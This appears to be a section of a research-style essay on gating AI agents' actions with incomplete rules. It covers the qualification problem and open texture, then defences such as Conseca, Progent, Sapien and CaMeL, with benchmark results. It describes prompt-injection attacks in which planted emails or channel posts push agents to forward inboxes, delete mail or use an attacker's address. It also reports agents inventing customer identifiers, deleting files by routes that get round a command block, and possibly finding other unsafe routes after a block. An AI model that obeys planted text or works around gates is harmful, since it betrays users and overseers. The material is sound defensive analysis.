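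Choosing the numbers still takes judgement. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reports that some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business, exempted certain order types from price checks, or let an exchange choose their limits. An order that would be routine for a large company's shares can move the price of a rarely traded stock. But a firm that discovers such a mistake can usually correct it by changing a number.

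### "Clean up my folders"

Suresh Sridharan, whose company Saviynt sells a gateway that checks agents' requests, told SC Media that an instruction like "Clean up my folders" could mean deleting the folders or organising them. Suppose the owner of the small firm gives this instruction for a folder called Documents and confirms that the agent may delete files. The gate still needs conditions that determine which ones. Here are three that a developer might try:

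| The agent may delete a file only if | A harmful deletion this allows | A useful deletion this forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has opened it for 90 days | The only copy of a signed lease | An installer that the owner finished with yesterday |
| An identical copy exists | A logo that a website project loads from its own subfolder | Nine old drafts of a brochure, each slightly different |
| It is inside Documents | A report in a shared subfolder, which then disappears from colleagues' computers too | Several gigabytes of temporary files stored elsewhere |

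A gate with good records can check all three conditions exactly. Requiring all three protects the lease, because no copy of it exists, but doesn't protect the logo if the owner last worked on the website in spring. It also blocks deletion of the installer, the drafts and the temporary files, because each added condition can only shrink the set of permitted deletions.

The developer could add an exception for website projects and wait for the next complaint. Knight took this approach before its large loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight's changes afterwards were meant only to prevent that exact problem from recurring.

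### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls the difficulty of listing every condition for an action the "qualification problem". Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However long the list, anyone can think of a missing requirement. McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver suggests using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one, and then a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

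McCarthy's answer was to state that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then to assume that nothing prevents it except what follows from the known facts. He called this method circumscription. If *A*(*P*) is a statement of the known facts about a predicate *P*, circumscription adds the assumption

*A*(*Φ*) ∧ ∀*x* (*Φ*(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → *Φ*(*x*)),

where *Φ* can be any predicate. If *Φ* fits everything known about *P* and applies only to things that *P* applies to, then *P* applies to nothing else. In other words, *P* applies to as few things as the facts allow.

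Suppose the only recorded reason not to delete a file is a lock on it, and this file has no lock. Under circumscription, the only reasons are those that the recorded facts imply, so there is no reason to keep this file. If someone then records that the firm's lawyer needs it, that conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

A planner needs some assumption of this kind, or it would never act. But a gate that makes the same assumption allows every action that no recorded fact forbids. McCarthy wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles but only "a rule of conjecture" in life, and that its conclusions are correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. If a planner is wrong about the boat, somebody notices when the crossing fails, but if a gate is wrong about the lawyer, the deletion goes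 through and no failure reveals the mistake.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either. McCarthy points out that people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) later combined a treatment of this problem with a solution to the "frame problem", the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. That makes the reasoning more complete, but someone still has to record that the lawyer needs the file.

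### Words that don't settle new cases

Rules have a further problem, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule never decided how much quiet they would give up for children who enjoy such toys, so a better dictionary wouldn't settle the question. Hart traces this to two human limits. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are unsettled for the cases they haven't considered.

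The ambiguities in the shop's refund rule were milder, because somebody had already identified the possible readings and a manager could choose between them. With the toy car, nobody notices that there is a choice to make until the case comes up. The word "duplicate" can cause the same trouble. An owner's phone might save two versions of every photo, one full-sized and one smaller for sharing, and an owner who agreed to have duplicates deleted may never have thought about these pairs. A developer can define duplicates as files with identical contents, which a machine can check. Hart objects that fixing a meaning like this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

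Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even clear words don't settle whether a rule applies. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks whether the rule would forbid a memorial made from a truck used in the Second World War. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule's purpose extends to it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarises Fuller as claiming that a rule's language alone can never determine a legal outcome. Similarly, a backup copy is a duplicate under any definition, but the owner wants to keep it because it's identical.

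Hart answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that general words would be useless if most cases weren't plain. Legal systems leave many of the unclear cases for someone to decide later. A legislature can require a "fair rate" and have a regulator work out what that means for each industry, and courts decide after an accident whether someone took reasonable care. Rule 15c3-5 similarly requires "appropriate" limits and leaves the numbers to brokers. But a later decision helps only if the action can wait for it or someone can repair the harm.

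### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied contracts that don't cover every situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the goals that designers give AI systems to such contracts. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, because describing every possibility would cost too much, and because courts can't verify some of the things the parties care about. So a gap can remain even when everyone has foreseen the case. For example, the owner of some files could tell an AI agent to "delete only files I won't miss", and both might understand what that means, but no record would show which files those are.

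Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The reward doesn't account for a vase in the robot's path, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. They propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

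Language models have learned a lot about these customs from human writing, and many would probably steer around the vase. Unwritten conditions are therefore less of a problem for the agent, but the gate still has nothing to check. A judge outside the agent could apply the same customs, although it would sometimes be wrong.

### Tools that accept any command

A transfer tool has fields for a payee and an amount, so a developer can list what it does. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, usually appears to the agent as a tool with a single field that accepts any text. If a developer blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on Linux and macOS, the agent can still delete a file by using the `find` program's delete option, moving another file over it, or writing a short script, and it may do this without trying to evade a rule.

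No list of forbidden commands can be complete, because the agent can always write a new program, and no method can determine what every program will do from its code. Checking a program's effects is more promising. Programs normally reach files through a fixed set of requests to the operating system, so each of these ways of deleting a file ends in a request to remove, rename or overwrite something. Tether, the monitor by Sistla and colleagues, relies on this.

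At this level, however, a gate can't make some of the distinctions that matter to the owner. Saving a new version of a report can produce the same request as destroying the old version. Effects on other computers are even harder to distinguish. If a script deletes files through an online storage service, the owner's operating system may detect only an encrypted connection. The gate then needs a separate list of actions for each service the agent can reach.

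### Permitted steps with a harmful result

Suppose the agent searches Documents for duplicates and finds the same contract in two subfolders, "Clients" and "Archive". It is allowed to delete either copy because the other exists. If the gate checks both deletions against the list from the original search, it will allow both and the contract will be gone.

Rechecking before each deletion solves this, but only once a developer has noticed the problem. Barke and Murali give other examples, such as a shopping agent whose purchases are each acceptable but together exceed the budget, and an agent that schedules meetings that are each valid but overlap. These failures are easy to prevent once someone identifies what to track, such as the total spent or the hours already booked. Reviewing every combination of actions is impractical, because 20 permitted kinds of action allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences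 of five steps.

It's usually better to set a condition on the result. "At least one copy of every file must remain" protects the contract whatever steps the agent takes, and a budget works the same way. But this works only if the harm affects something a gate can measure. If the agent renames hundreds of files and reorganizes them more logically, every file will still exist, but the owner may be unable to find anything.

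### Purpose

Whether a deletion is right can also depend on why the owner asked for the clean-up. If the disk is full, the agent should look for large videos. If the owner is about to give the computer to a new employee, the agent should remove personal papers, including recent ones with no other copy. If the owner just wants to find things more easily, the agent may not need to delete anything. The files are identical in all three cases, and nothing on the disk records the reason.

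Sridharan suggests that a gateway should compare an agent's requests with the agent's intended purpose and stop a deletion that doesn't seem to match. The gateway can't rely on the agent to supply the purpose, or any other fact. If the owner chooses the purpose from a menu, the gateway can rely on it, but it will be no more detailed than the options on the menu.

Some purposes can be written as limits on access. In another of Sridharan's examples, an agent that needs one employee's sales opportunities retrieves everyone's and then filters them. A rule that restricts the agent to that employee's records prevents this, even if the gate has no information about the agent's purpose. The SC Media article quotes only Saviynt staff and gives no test results, so it doesn't show how well a gateway can recognise purposes that can't be written that way.

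Stock trading has this problem too. Whether a series of trades manipulates the market often depends on what the trader was trying to achieve, which the order doesn't show. Rule 15c3-5 requires surveillance staff to receive reports immediately after trades, and FINRA criticises firms that fail to review completed trades for possible manipulation. So although trading has exact pre-trade checks, people still have to look for some violations afterwards.

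### Forbidding only the worst harms

Perhaps a gate could work without complete conditions, by forbidding a short list of serious, irreversible harms and leaving everything else to the agent. Hart's chapter supports this idea. He argues that the law can forbid killing in advance, even though people kill in very different circumstances, because very few considerations outweigh protecting life. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to describe.

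In the folder example, a rule against permanent deletion would help a lot. The agent could move files to the recycle bin instead, and the owner could restore the lease or the logo from there. The developer wouldn't have to define "duplicate" or predict which files the owner will need.

The approach works less well for the firm's other tasks. People rarely need to kill anyone, but office work involves many actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending emails and making payments. An assistant that can't do either is of little use to the firm. If it can, the firm has to specify which emails and payments are acceptable, and it faces all the earlier difficulties again.

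Reversible actions can also cause permanent losses. If the agent moves the logo to the recycle bin on the day of a sale, the website may look broken for hours, and restoring the file won't bring back customers who left.

A short list also covers only the harms that someone thought of. Barke and Murali describe a rule that lets an agent answer any email except one from a no-reply address. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then answers has followed the rule, because the rule doesn't mention passwords. A developer can add a condition about passwords, but Barke and Murali doubt that every harm can be expressed formally. One of their examples is graphic images, because cultures differ on what counts as graphic.

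A firm should still forbid the worst harms, especially those that a machine can recognise and the task rarely requires, such as permanent deletion. But an action that causes none of the forbidden harms may still be inadmissible.

### Denying whatever isn't listed

The opposite default blocks every action that the policy doesn't explicitly permit. If Barke and Murali's agent may only read and answer emails, a gate can block a separate action that leaks the password. But if the agent writes the password in an answer, this default doesn't block the leak, because answering is permitted. The firm would still need a condition on what the answers contain.

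This default can also stop a lot of legitimate work. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and each step has a 95% chance of being on the permitted list, independently of the others. The agent then has about a 21% chance of finishing without a block. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 74%. In practice, unlisted steps probably cluster in unusual tasks, so some tasks would finish without a block and others would stop repeatedly. Similarly, Althoubi's strictest editing tool almost never corrupted a file but left about half of the simple edits to changed files undone.

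The firm could set the gate to require the owner's approval for each unlisted step, but people often approve even dangerous requests, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of coding sessions.

Denying by default causes a broker little trouble, because nearly every legitimate order has the same few fields and an unusual one can wait for staff to review it. But the owner of the Documents folder wanted an agent so that they wouldn't have to go through the files one by one. Listing every file the agent may delete would take most of the effort it was supposed to save.

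## How can an agent be kept within bounds when the conditions are incomplete?

The owner of the Documents folder needs a way to use an agent without listing every file it may delete. Developers can manage with fewer conditions in four main ways. They can write conditions for one task at a time, fix the agent's plan before it reads anything a stranger wrote, make its actions reversible, or have it ask a person.

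### A policy for one task

If one payment rule covers every task, it must either allow transfers, which puts the user's money at risk even when the agent is only summarising an inbox, or forbid them, which stops the agent from paying a refund. Conditions for a single request can be stricter, because the request needs only a few of the agent's tools.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy as soon as a request arrives. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer considers safe, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. It receives no emails or file contents, so nobody can plant instructions for it there. In one example, Alice asks an agent to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The model writes these rules, each with a reason that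 a person can check:

| Tool | May the agent use it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent" |
| Delete email | No | None |

The agent then reads the inbox. If a message there contains an instruction to delete the others, ordinary code compares the agent's proposed call with the policy and blocks it. But the policy doesn't restrict the content of emails, so the agent could send the whole inbox to any colleague under the subject "urgent". The patterns can also match any part of an address, so one ending in "@work.com.example" would pass.

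On 20 office tasks, an agent using the older Gemini 1.5 Pro model completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion scored 12.2, but it didn't stop the agent from forwarding messages about security vulnerabilities when a planted email told it to. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used only one planted email and a small set of invented tasks, so it gives little idea of how often Conseca would fail.

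The exception points to a more basic limit. If a user asks an agent to do whatever their manager's email says, Conseca has to write the policy before anyone has read the email.

### Permissions that change during the run

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

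| What the agent has learned | Proposed permissions | How Progent handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | Search for that one email | Installs them as the first policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Add reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Asks for approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Post only to "alice" | Applies them automatically |
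| A planted message tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger | Add sending email, if the message fools the model that writes the policy | Asks for approval, which the user can refuse |

If the user refuses, Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox, and the agent can still post its summary.

The model that proposes these changes has to read untrusted text, so Progent doesn't rely on it to decide which ones are safe. A solver compares the policies instead. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

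*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Planted text therefore can't add a permission unless the approver accepts it. The guarantee covers only which calls the agent may make, and the example policy lets the agent post any text to "alice".

With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. However, Shi and colleagues accepted every proposed expansion in these runs to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check didn't contribute to the results. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which cut the rate to 2.5% on its own. The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel is within its permissions.

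A later proposal, *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), gives the agent short-lived permissions that can narrow the user's authority but never widen it. Each source of information may fill in only certain parts of a permission.

### Policies that depend on earlier results

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Conseca, built by the same researchers and two colleagues. The successor's policies specify sequences of calls and can refer to earlier results. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only the amount on its invoice.

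If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, Sapien first permits only fetching the page, then writes the rest of the policy from the page's contents. Progent would treat the new permissions as an expansion and prompt for approval. In Sapien, the user's request already counts as delegating this decision to the page, so anyone who can edit the page can influence what the agent may do.

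Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien under harsher assumptions than Shi and colleagues used for Progent. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and can fool any language model that reads the attacker's text. They checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote separately for each task. Toolathlon is a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications.

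| Attacks | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Sapien did worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs. One attacker wanted an interview summary to describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire", which requires the same tool and file as an honest summary. On both benchmarks, more than four fifths of the attacks Sapien allowed depended on the meaning of text in this way.

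Sapien had little effect on usefulness. With it, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. But it made them slower. Tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

A policy for one task also can't be more precise than the request. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, so "Clean up my folders" could let an agent delete every file in Documents.

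### A plan that strangers can't change

In all of these systems, the agent still chooses its next call after reading untrusted text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes that choice. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text such as emails, but it has no tools and can only return data. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches labels to every value, called capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it.

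Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan, adapted from Nikolaou and colleagues' example, has three lines:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker has posted a message in the channel that gives Eve's address as Bob's and includes an instruction to forward all private files to her. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the messages as untrusted. On the second line, the attack fools the quarantined model, which returns Eve's address. The model can't forward any files, because it has no tools and the program contains no step that forwards them. But the address is wrong, and it keeps the untrusted label.

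Before the third line runs, a policy written by the developer checks the labels. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message. It would block the message even if the channel contained Bob's real address, because the label shows where the address came from, not whether it's correct. The user can avoid this by typing the address into the request.

A developer could choose a different condition. In a similar example, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) accepts an untrusted recipient if the subject and body are trusted. Eve would then learn there is a meeting at 3pm, but the attacker couldn't add anything to the message. CaMeL therefore still needs conditions, but one rule about where data comes from can cover many tasks.

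The labels matter because separating the two models isn't enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers a plan that reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, has the quarantined model write a reply, and sends it to the stranger. Instructions in the email can make the model quote the notes. If the label on the notes allows only Alice to read them, the interpreter can refuse to send the reply. The paper also shows that labels don't protect every plan if they track data but not the plan's choices. For example, a plan might reply "yes" if the notes mention a price above €700 and "no" otherwise. The reply reveals whether the notes mention such a price, even though neither word comes from them.

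### What the fixed plan costs

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stops attacks well but completes fewer tasks than some other defences. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, when adapted versions of several defences were tested, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw's own system each completed 59. In Shi and colleagues' tests, which used a different set-up, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent.

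The number of completed tasks varies with the set-up. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5. In another 17, both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked the plan, even though there was no attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that agents completed substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents.

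A fixed plan must anticipate whatever the agent might find. This is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, where a window may open in the wrong place or a button may be missing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for the AgentDojo benchmark.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before the interpreter runs it, much as Soteria does. Suppose a security agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but its plan contains a path that skips the approval. CaMeLoT finds that path and returns it to the privileged model, which can correct the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on tool calls as checks of this kind. The other six depend at least partly on facts that aren't available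 until the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

For the Documents folder, a CaMeL plan might use the quarantined model to label each file as junk or not, then delete the files labeled junk. Text in a file then couldn't make the agent send an email. But which files get deleted would still depend on text that a stranger may have written, and on what the model counts as junk.

### Actions that can be taken back

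The gate doesn't need a condition to prevent a mistake that the owner can reverse. Developers can make an action reversible, or they can stage it by preparing it in full but delaying its effect.

| Method | What happens to the action | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Recycle bin | The gate replaces "delete" with "move to the bin" | Someone or something empties the bin |
| Dry run | The agent lists the changes without making them | The agent makes the changes |
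| Transaction | The database groups several changes and can cancel them all | The database commits the changes |
| Delayed sending | The gate holds an email or payment for a set time | The time runs out |

Each method needs a few conditions of its own. The gate has to stop the agent from emptying the bin, because that would delete the files permanently. After a dry run, the gate should allow only the listed changes, and only to files that haven't changed since the agent made the list. The owner also has to accept the drawbacks. For example, if the disk is full, moving large videos to a bin on the same disk won't free any space.

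Delaying a message helps only if someone looks at it or new information, such as the accountant's fraud review of Keller Printing, arrives before it goes out. As with any queued payment, the gate has to repeat its checks just before sending.

Tether, the monitor by Sistla and colleagues, already stages typed commands in this way. It can detect and block a command that interacts with a database or a background program, but it can't run such a command provisionally. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest an "undo log" that would let users review an agent's actions and possibly reverse them, but their prototype doesn't include one.

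Some effects can't be undone by any of these methods. Once a stranger has read the firm's customer list, deleting the email doesn't make them forget it. As Ray points out, a gate can't retract a payment after it has gone through. The bank or the payee may return the money, but that's their decision. If a delayed order misses the printer's deadline, releasing it later won't get the brochures printed in time for the sale. If the assistant mistakenly tells an employee that they have been dismissed, a correction and an apology may not restore the employee's trust. Staging can postpone such effects and give someone time to prevent them, but it can't reverse them.

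### When to ask a person

A gate should ask a person when that person has information the gate lacks, or when a mistake would be expensive and permanent. Suppose *p* is the probability that an action is wrong, *L* is the loss that nobody could recover, *r* is the probability that the person would notice the mistake, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Ignoring the risk that the person refuses a correct action, asking is worthwhile when

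*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

For a €5,000 payment to a new supplier with a 1% chance of fraud, a reviewer who notices 90% of frauds saves an average of €45. For a €20 order with the same risk, the saving is 18 cents, which is less than the reviewer's time is worth.

In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so *r* may be low. At that rate, reviewing the €5,000 payment saves an average of €6.80. The refusal rate doesn't show whether testers who failed to refuse a dangerous command misjudged it or never read it.

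In Progent's tests with manual approval, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, but that result depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that a security-conscious user would reject every inappropriate permission. With a user who accepts everything, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. On this benchmark, even a perfect reviewer could have reduced the rate by only one percentage point.

People who see many approval prompts may stop examining them, which is known as approval fatigue. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies written for each task to cause much less of it, but they didn't test this with users. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates would have needed approval, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully people would review the requests.

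Letting the agent retry before the gate asks the user can also reduce the number of prompts. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked 233 calls across 108 tasks with no attack present, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. Asking about every block would have interrupted the user about twice per task. Waiting for one retry first would have reduced that to about 37 prompts in total, or roughly one every three tasks.

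Retrying worked less well on AgentDojo, where an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 blocked ones. Most of the blocked calls would have made the change the user had asked for, so the agent had no other way to do the task. In one case, a check rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the system had stored it as a one-time payment. The user could have settled this with one answer, but Sapien returns refusals only to the agent, to avoid making people do the work of enforcement.

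A useful prompt contains facts from the gate's own records, such as "€5,000 to an account added today. The bank can't recall this payment." The agent's explanation is less reliable because it may repeat what a fraudster wrote. Asking before the work begins can also help. If an inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version of Sapien could ask which one the user means. In the Documents folder example, the agent could ask whether the disk is full or the owner is giving the computer away.

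### Combining the methods

The methods help with different obstacles, so one can cover part of what another leaves open.

| Method | Obstacle it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for one task | No fixed rule suits every task | Vague requests, and harmful text sent through permitted tools | Time to write the policy |
| Fixed plan with labels | Nobody can list everything a stranger's text might try | Mistakes in the plan, and choices based on untrusted text | Fewer completed tasks |
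| Reversible or staged actions | Nobody can foresee every harmful change | Disclosure, lost time and other people's reactions | Storage and delay |
| Approval | Records don't show what the user wants | Mistakes that the person doesn't notice | Interruptions |

Before cleaning up the Documents folder, the agent could ask why the owner wants it done. A policy for that task could then allow the agent only to move files from Documents to the recycle bin. The owner could check a dry-run list before the agent moves anything, and could restore the website's logo if they overlooked it.

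Payments are harder because they can't be undone as easily as moving a file to the recycle bin. If Keller sends an invoice, a policy for the task can fix the payee and the amount. A rule about labels can require the account number to come from the supplier register, which stops a fraudster from changing it by email. The firm can also hold the payment until the afternoon and have the owner approve it. But if Keller invoices the firm for brochures it never delivered, the payment will pass all of these checks unless the owner remembers that the brochures didn't arrive.

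## Do agents behind such checks finish their work safely?

A gate that blocks every improper payment doesn't help the firm much if its suppliers never get paid. To measure compliance and completed work together, researchers split the success rate (SR), the share of tasks that end in the correct state, into two parts. The safe success rate (SSR) is the share of tasks that end correctly with no violation along the way. The unsafe success rate (USR) is the share that end correctly despite at least one violation. If *r* is 1 for a task that ends correctly and *v* is 1 for a task with a violation (both are otherwise 0), then over *n* tasks

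SR = Σ *r* / *n*

SSR = Σ *r*(1 − *v*) / *n*

USR = SR − SSR.

Suppose the firm's assistant attempts the same 100 tasks in three set-ups:

| | Correct, no violation | Correct, with a violation | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Exact gate | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Gate with false blocks | 28 | 0 | 72 |

Without a gate, the SR is 50%, the SSR 35% and the USR 15%. The exact gate blocks all 15 unsafe routes, and the assistant finds a permitted route in five of those tasks, so the SR falls to 40% and the SSR rises to 40%. The last gate also stops 12 tasks that broke no rule, so the firm gets less safe work done than with no gate. The runs in *BABA-Bench*, which had no such gate, work out to an SR of 47%, an SSR of 34% and a USR of 13%.

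None of these rates counts violations in failed tasks. An assistant that pays a stranger and then gives up counts only as a failure, so a test should also report how many runs contained a violation.

### A language model as the verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the three rates on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, with 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups. In the first, the software ran every tool call the model proposed. In the second, the model also wrote a plan before each step, and the same model, given a separate prompt, acted as a verifier that approved or rejected each proposed call. This verifier applied only general standards. The third set-up added the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the model received the reason and could try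 again. Each model ran every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

A script then searched the records for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit agreement, and using an identifier that the agent had invented or that didn't come from retrieved data. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the safe success rate.

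| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier without the policy | Verifier with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The paper's headline result is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the SSR stayed below 5% in most settings. The SSR was just as low without a verifier, and adding one never reduced it. In GLM's airline runs, safe successes rose from 1 in 150 episodes without a verifier to 8 with the first verifier and 7 with the second. The models completed fewer than 30% of tasks in every set-up, so the SSR couldn't have been high regardless of the verifier.

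Allowing more turns didn't help much. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased the success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, to as many as 80, added nothing. The 3.2% is puzzling because the same model completed about 21% of retail tasks under the 15-turn limit in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues say the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable because the simulated customer behaved randomly in each, but that seems a weak explanation for such a large difference.

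### Invented identifiers

The most common violation was using made-up identifiers, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS's retail episodes and 68.9% of GLM's airline episodes. In one retail episode, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked the customer up as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the benchmark counted the episode as a success.

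That episode had no verifier, and a verifier might not have stopped the call. The agent called a tool that searches for a customer's ID, and the verifier was instructed in its prompt to approve all such tools, since the agent has to get the ID somehow.

Sah and colleagues propose a "strict grounding gate", in which code rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. This is an exact condition on the trace, but they haven't tested it. The first search in a conversation has no earlier results, so the gate would also have to accept details from the customer's messages. It would then block "John Doe", because the customer never gave that name.

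The script that counted violations may have been too strict. Sah and colleagues reproduce an airline episode in which the policy verifier blocks GPT-OSS from refunding a ticket. The agent explains the rule to the customer, hands the case to a human and gets full marks. They present this as a safe recovery, yet they report no safe successes for that model and verifier on airline tasks. The customer in this episode typed their own user ID. If the script counted every identifier that didn't come from a tool as a violation, it would have counted this one, which might explain some of the zeros in their results.

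### What the study tested

The 94% is also hard to interpret because the paper describes it in three ways. The abstract calls it a share of actions and the introduction a share of episodes. The results section defines it as the chance that the verifier intercepts a non-compliant proposal, and reports it for GPT-OSS on retail tasks.

Even this version doesn't fit the other figures. If 93.7% of that model's retail episodes contained an invented identifier, then at least 625 of the 690 episodes with a verifier did, even if every episode without a verifier did too. To intercept 94% of violations, the verifier would have had to block about 16 violations for each one it let through, or some 10,000 in total. The study's counts imply fewer than 2,700 rejections across both models and all tasks. The 94% must therefore refer to a narrower set of violations than the SSR, so the contrast between the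 two numbers is misleading.

The study didn't test a gate that halts an action, because the software executed the last proposal anyway after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and one of those ended in success, so it doesn't explain the low rates. Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if these episodes had stopped at the third rejection, and the SR hardly changed. But a recalculation can't show what the agents would have done if the gate had kept refusing. The larger weakness is that the verifier was the same small model as the agent, so it may have made the same mistakes.

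The paper also reports that agents rarely recovered after a block, with recovery rates from 21% down to nearly zero. The 21% is the share of GPT-OSS's blocked airline episodes that still ended in success. That model's success rate across all episodes in the same set-up was 23.3%, so a block made little difference. The zero for retail is based on three rejections that the paper classes as safety-related. Under the paper's broader measure, the retail recovery rates with the policy verifier were 17.4% for GPT-OSS and 6.1% for GLM, again close to their overall success rates. All these figures include unsafe successes, so they don't show how often an agent found a compliant way to finish the task.

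### Does blocking lead to other violations?

Dantas and colleagues interpret the study more boldly. In their abstract, they attribute the low SSR to agents that "found other unsafe routes" after a block. In their account, the monitor recognises and blocks an invented identifier, and the agent then invents another.

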